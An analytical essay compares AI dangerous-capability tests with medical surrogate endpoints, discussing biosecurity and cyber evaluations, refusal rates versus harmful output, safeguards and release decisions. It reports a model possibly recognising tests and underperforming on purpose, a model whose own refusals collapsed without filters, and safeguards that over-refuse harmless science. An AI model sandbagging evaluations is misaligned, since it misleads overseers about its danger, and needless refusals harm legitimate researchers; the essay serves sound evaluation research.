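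Different attackers also face different limits. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a lone actor mainly lacks expertise and practical skill, an organised group can pool both, and an insider can get around checks that would stop an outsider. States gain relatively less from AI because they already have specialists, but even a small gain could matter more for them. Because a single score can't capture the limiting step for all of these attackers, the review recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

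### Help by a route the test leaves out

Torcetrapib improved patients' cholesterol but harmed them in some way cholesterol tests could not detect. A new model could likewise score no higher than its predecessor on biology questions and still be more useful to an attacker, because it helps with steps the questions don't cover.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra show how this might happen. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test as about 61%, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. The model did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on questions about human pathogens and worse on two other biology tests, so SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability. Yet Mowshowitz's commentary on the release, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that this was the first model OpenAI had released that met its "High"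 threshold for AI self-improvement. If the skills behind that rating also help someone run a long biology project, which nobody has shown, tests of biological knowledge would not detect the added danger.

Laboratory automation is another possible route. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes three experiments in which a liquid-handling robot correctly assembled DNA by following scripts written by an OpenAI model. A trial of novices working by hand would miss this kind of help. These findings show that omitted routes exist, but they don't show that a model with reassuring scores has caused harm through one, so an AI counterpart of the torcetrapib failure is still only a possibility.

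### When an old relationship breaks at high scores

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, applies an earlier classification of the ways this happens to AI testing. Two of the four types resemble drug failures. In the causal type, changing the measure does not change the thing it stands for, as with premature heartbeats. In the extremal type, a relationship that held over the usual range breaks down at extreme values, as doctors suspected with haemoglobin. The survey warns that diagnosing either type requires evidence of the mechanism, not just a disappointing result.

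Recent cybersecurity tests show how abruptly performance can change. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network. The network's design had passed a security review, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the last one, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12.

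A tester who extrapolated from Sol's failures would have badly underestimated its successors. This does not prove that a proxy failed, since an easier test might have shown an equally sharp rise. But a proxy could plausibly fail this way, because small improvements at each step of a long attack multiply. ACCORD and CHOIR gave only weak support to the idea that a surrogate has a useful range, so the evidence for this kind of failure may prove stronger in AI than in medicine.

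A score can also stop rising while the danger continues to grow. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used AI tests, 29 of which had largely stopped separating the best models from one another. This can happen well before scores reach 100%, for example if the questions that models still miss are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. A flat score on such a test is poor evidence that a new model is no more dangerous than the last.

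### Safeguards as treatments

Developers add safeguards to raise a model's refusal rate or remove some of its dangerous knowledge, much as doctors prescribe drugs to lower blood pressure. In both cases, a better measurement is a reason to adopt the drug or safeguard, so the surrogate paradox is a direct concern.

Withholding knowledge from a model has already proved less secure than it looked. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. This limited what the released model knew, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that other researchers later gave it a modest ability in the excluded area.

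Refusals are hard to interpret because they can come from the model or from the provider's filter. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents 107 biology tasks, some of which concealed a hazard. In most set-ups tested, the filter blocked more requests than the model declined. The refusal rate therefore described the model and filter together, and would not apply to anyone using the model without the filter.

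SecureBio found a weakness of this kind in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. It tested several versions, with different safeguards, on the same high-risk biology task:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Filters off, early version | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated version | 100% |
| Full safeguards, as released to the public | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request even with the filters off. After SecureBio reported the change, OpenAI supplied the updated version. Anyone who had tested only the fully protected model would have seen a perfect score before and after the fix.

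The lost layer matters because filters sometimes fail, and developers switch them off for some trusted users. Suppose that a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and that the model independently refuses 98% of those. Then 1 dangerous request in 5,000 gets an answer. If the model refuses only 2%, about 1 in 100 gets an answer, which is nearly 50 times as many. A short test of the complete system would probably show no problem in either case.

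### More refusals and more dangerous output

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao et al., 2026) compares how often models refuse with what they produce when they don't. Its test, SPIKE-Bench, consists of 631 requests to design toxin proteins. A program checks whether the model complied, whether its answer contains a sequence that resembles a natural protein, and whether a classifier predicts that the sequence is toxic. The functional harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers pass all three checks.

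Across 32 models, the refusal rate had almost no correlation with this measure (−0.05). Five of the models show why:

| Model | Requests refused | Requests that produced a flagged sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 24.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0% | 0% |

Ministral refused no requests, but it was so bad at writing protein sequences that none of its output passed the checks. GPT-5.2 refused two-fifths of the requests but produced about as many flagged sequences as DeepSeek-V3, which refused none. Very high refusal rates were informative, since all five models that refused more than 90% of requests had a functional harmfulness rate of 1.1% or less. Among the other 27 models, those that refused more tended to produce more flagged sequences (correlation of 0.47).

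Quan and colleagues attribute the link between refusing requests and being more dangerous to ability, because the models that refused some requests were also better at producing protein sequences. Refusing requests does not itself make a model more dangerous. The comparison of epoetin doses in the CHOIR trial was confounded in a similar way.

A comparison of different models does not show what happens when a developer adds a safeguard to one of them. Quan and colleagues also tested this, adding six safeguards in turn to each of three models. In all 18 combinations, refusals rose and flagged sequences fell. The direction is unsurprising, because a refused request can't produce a sequence. The sizes of the two changes matched less well, as some of the results for Gemini 3 Flash show:

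| Safeguard added | Requests refused | Requests that produced a flagged sequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 50.7% |
| A general safety instruction | 12.5% | 28.1% |
| ShieldGemma, a general-purpose filter | 28.2% | 40.3% |
| Llama Guard, another general-purpose filter | 85.1% | 7.4% |
| BioSafe-Guard, Quan and colleagues' own filter | 98.9% | 0.5% |

A developer choosing between the safety instruction and ShieldGemma by refusal rate would have picked ShieldGemma, although the instruction prevented about twice as many flagged sequences. With the instruction, the model more often replied without giving a usable sequence, and the refusal rate doesn't include those replies. This is close to a failure of trial-level association, with safeguards in place of drugs, though the evidence comes from one model and one set of requests.

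The functional harmfulness rate is itself a proxy. Quan and colleagues did not make any of the proteins, to avoid creating sequences known to be harmful, so they can't say whether any would fold, reach a target or poison anyone. The classifier predicts toxicity only from the mix of amino acids, and for a typical model it labelled about 95% of the sequences toxic. Gemini's typical sequence even scored better than the typical natural toxin on both measures of resemblance to a real protein, but this doesn't show that it is more poisonous. SPIKE-Bench therefore shows that refusals are a poor guide to another computer measurement, based on the content of the answer, but not how either relates to actual harm.

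### Meta's release of Code World Model

In May 2026, Meta published its safety assessment of Code World Model (CWM), a fairly small model for writing and analysing software. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* concludes that the model adds no frontier risk beyond what already exists, and Meta released it for anyone to download. The conclusion rests on a comparison with three models that were already public:

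| Cybersecurity test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP questions answered correctly | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Cybench challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Practice machines taken over, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private software attacks completed, out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Meta reports a similar pattern in biology and chemistry, with CWM at or below the level of the other models.

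A relative claim of this kind doesn't require as accurate a proxy as an absolute one, because the comparison still holds if a test exaggerates the danger of all four models equally. But the proxy must be able to detect a difference, and two of these tests barely could. No model took over a practice machine, and the models' results on the private attacks differed by only one success.

Meta calls its cyber tests "useful proxies" that leave out long, coordinated attacks and realistic company networks, and says that giving the models only basic tools may have underestimated what they can do. It also assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test what an expert could achieve by retraining CWM. This omission is serious because anyone can download and alter the model. Two models with equal scores at release might differ considerably after retraining.

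The conclusion is still plausible, because CWM did not stand out on any test and comparable models were already available. But the rule behind it sets no upper limit on danger. The WMDP scores have a margin of error of about two points, so a model could be slightly more capable than its rivals and still appear equal to them. It would then join the baseline for the next release. After ten such steps of one point each, the baseline would have risen ten points without any developer reporting an increase in risk.

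### OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 after concluding that it met the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity and the lower "High" threshold in biology and chemistry. Tests that resemble a real attack strongly support the cybersecurity conclusion. According to OpenAI, a model can meet the Critical threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on UK AISI's test network, which comes close to measuring that ability.

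Biology is a harder case because the biology rating implies that the model falls short of Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests used to assess the High threshold from those used for Critical, and lists others as informational. This sorting of tests is a simple version of the context of use that the FDA requires for a surrogate.

Some of the newer tests have little validation so far. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several. One measures whether the model can invent accurate and original methods in computational biology, which OpenAI calls a "useful proxy" for open-ended scientific creativity. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone. It covers steps that question-and-answer tests omit, but OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying,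 so the score can't support either alarm or reassurance.

OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous new ideas with a version of the model that had no safeguards. The experts found it weak at combining known biology into creative threats. But they used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so their result is better evidence about what a novice could get from the model than about what another expert could.

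The model may also have behaved differently because it recognised the tests. Mowshowitz reports that it showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did, and that some of its biology scores fell slightly. Mowshowitz worries that it may have underperformed on purpose, and doubts that it deserves a Critical rating in biology but is not confident of this. A small drop in scores is equally weak evidence of deliberate underperformance and of a safer model.

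After OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, it could no longer justify release by citing low ability, so the case for release depended on the safeguards. Tests then showed that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to misuse, and OpenAI had to adjust the limits on what they would answer. The decision therefore relied heavily on a score that improves because of a treatment adopted to improve it, which is the kind of proxy most exposed to the surrogate paradox.

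### The cost of false alarms

Safeguards, like drugs, can have side effects. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) point out that some models provide high-risk information while others refuse harmless scientific requests. They cite an earlier comparison of 32 models, where the models that blocked more harmful requests also tended to reject more harmless ones. A developer that measures only how many harmful requests a model blocks will count excessive caution as an improvement.

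Quan and colleagues' experiments show that safeguards can block many harmless requests. A general safety instruction raised gpt-oss-120b's refusal rate for toxin requests from 2.7% to 94.3%, but it also raised the rate for harmless protein requests from 0.4% to 18.2%. Llama Guard blocked 11.3% of the harmless requests, and BioSafe-Guard blocked 1%.

Even a 1% false-positive rate means many wrongly blocked requests when nearly all users are honest. Suppose that 100 of every million protein-design requests are malicious. A filter with BioSafe-Guard's error rates would block 99 of those and about 10,000 legitimate ones. With Llama Guard's false-positive rate, it would block about 113,000 legitimate requests. Many of these blocks would delay a researcher by only a few minutes, but others could hold up work on vaccines or treatments.

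Marshall and colleagues propose sorting biological information by risk to avoid much of this downside. Their test has 249 requests on the most dangerous topics, which models should refuse for all ordinary users, and 149 on research that could be misused, which models might answer for verified scientists. Another 144 concern harmless biology, and models should always answer them. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first two groups and zero on the third.

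Comparing the two errors only by how often they occur would be a mistake, because one missed request could matter more than thousands of unnecessary refusals. To justify a broad filter, a developer therefore needs to estimate how much danger it removes as well as count what it blocks.

### Can an unvalidated proxy justify precaution?

Developers have repeatedly taken precautions without proof that a model was dangerous. In 2025, OpenAI applied its High-level biology safeguards to GPT-5 although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out such help. OpenAI used the same reasoning about Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026.

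The argument for this approach is that the evidence needed depends on what is at stake. Let $p$ be the chance that a model is dangerous, $L$ the loss if a dangerous model goes out without precautions, and $C$ the cost of precautions that would prevent the loss. Precautions are worthwhile when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous, and that 80% of dangerous models but only 10% of harmless ones get a high score on some test. A high score then raises the chance of danger from 5% to about 30%, and a low score reduces it to about 1.2%. Whether precautions are worthwhile depends on the ratio of loss to cost:

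| Loss compared with the cost of precautions | Precautions worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds | After a high score (30%) | After a low score (1.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |

In the first case, a mediocre test is good enough to decide. In the second, the possible loss is large enough to justify precautions whatever the score, so the test doesn't affect the decision. A proxy can therefore support precaution even when it is far from being a validated surrogate.

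Critics can object that developers later use the same weak proxies to declare a model safe. Meta relied on tests it called partial proxies to conclude that CWM added no frontier risk. A company that says its tests are too crude to rule out danger when a model scores high can't treat low scores on those tests as precise.

The objection is sound, but a test can be used in both directions without inconsistency. A high score justifies precautions if false alarms are rare or do little enough harm, whereas a low score justifies dropping them only if the test seldom misses a dangerous model. The two claims need separate evidence. In the 1,000-fold case, the example test misses 20% of dangerous models, but it would have to miss fewer than about 1.7% for a low score to justify releasing a model without precautions.

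Bengio and colleagues warn that such misses may be getting more common because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. They also describe the opposite risk, that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. The formula assumes that precautions prevent the loss, and developers usually judge whether they do from refusal rates and similar scores. A weak proxy might therefore be good enough to justify adding a filter, while another weak proxy makes it falsely appear that the filter has solved the problem.

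Developers could address the objection by publishing how often their tests miss a positive control, a model already known to be dangerous.
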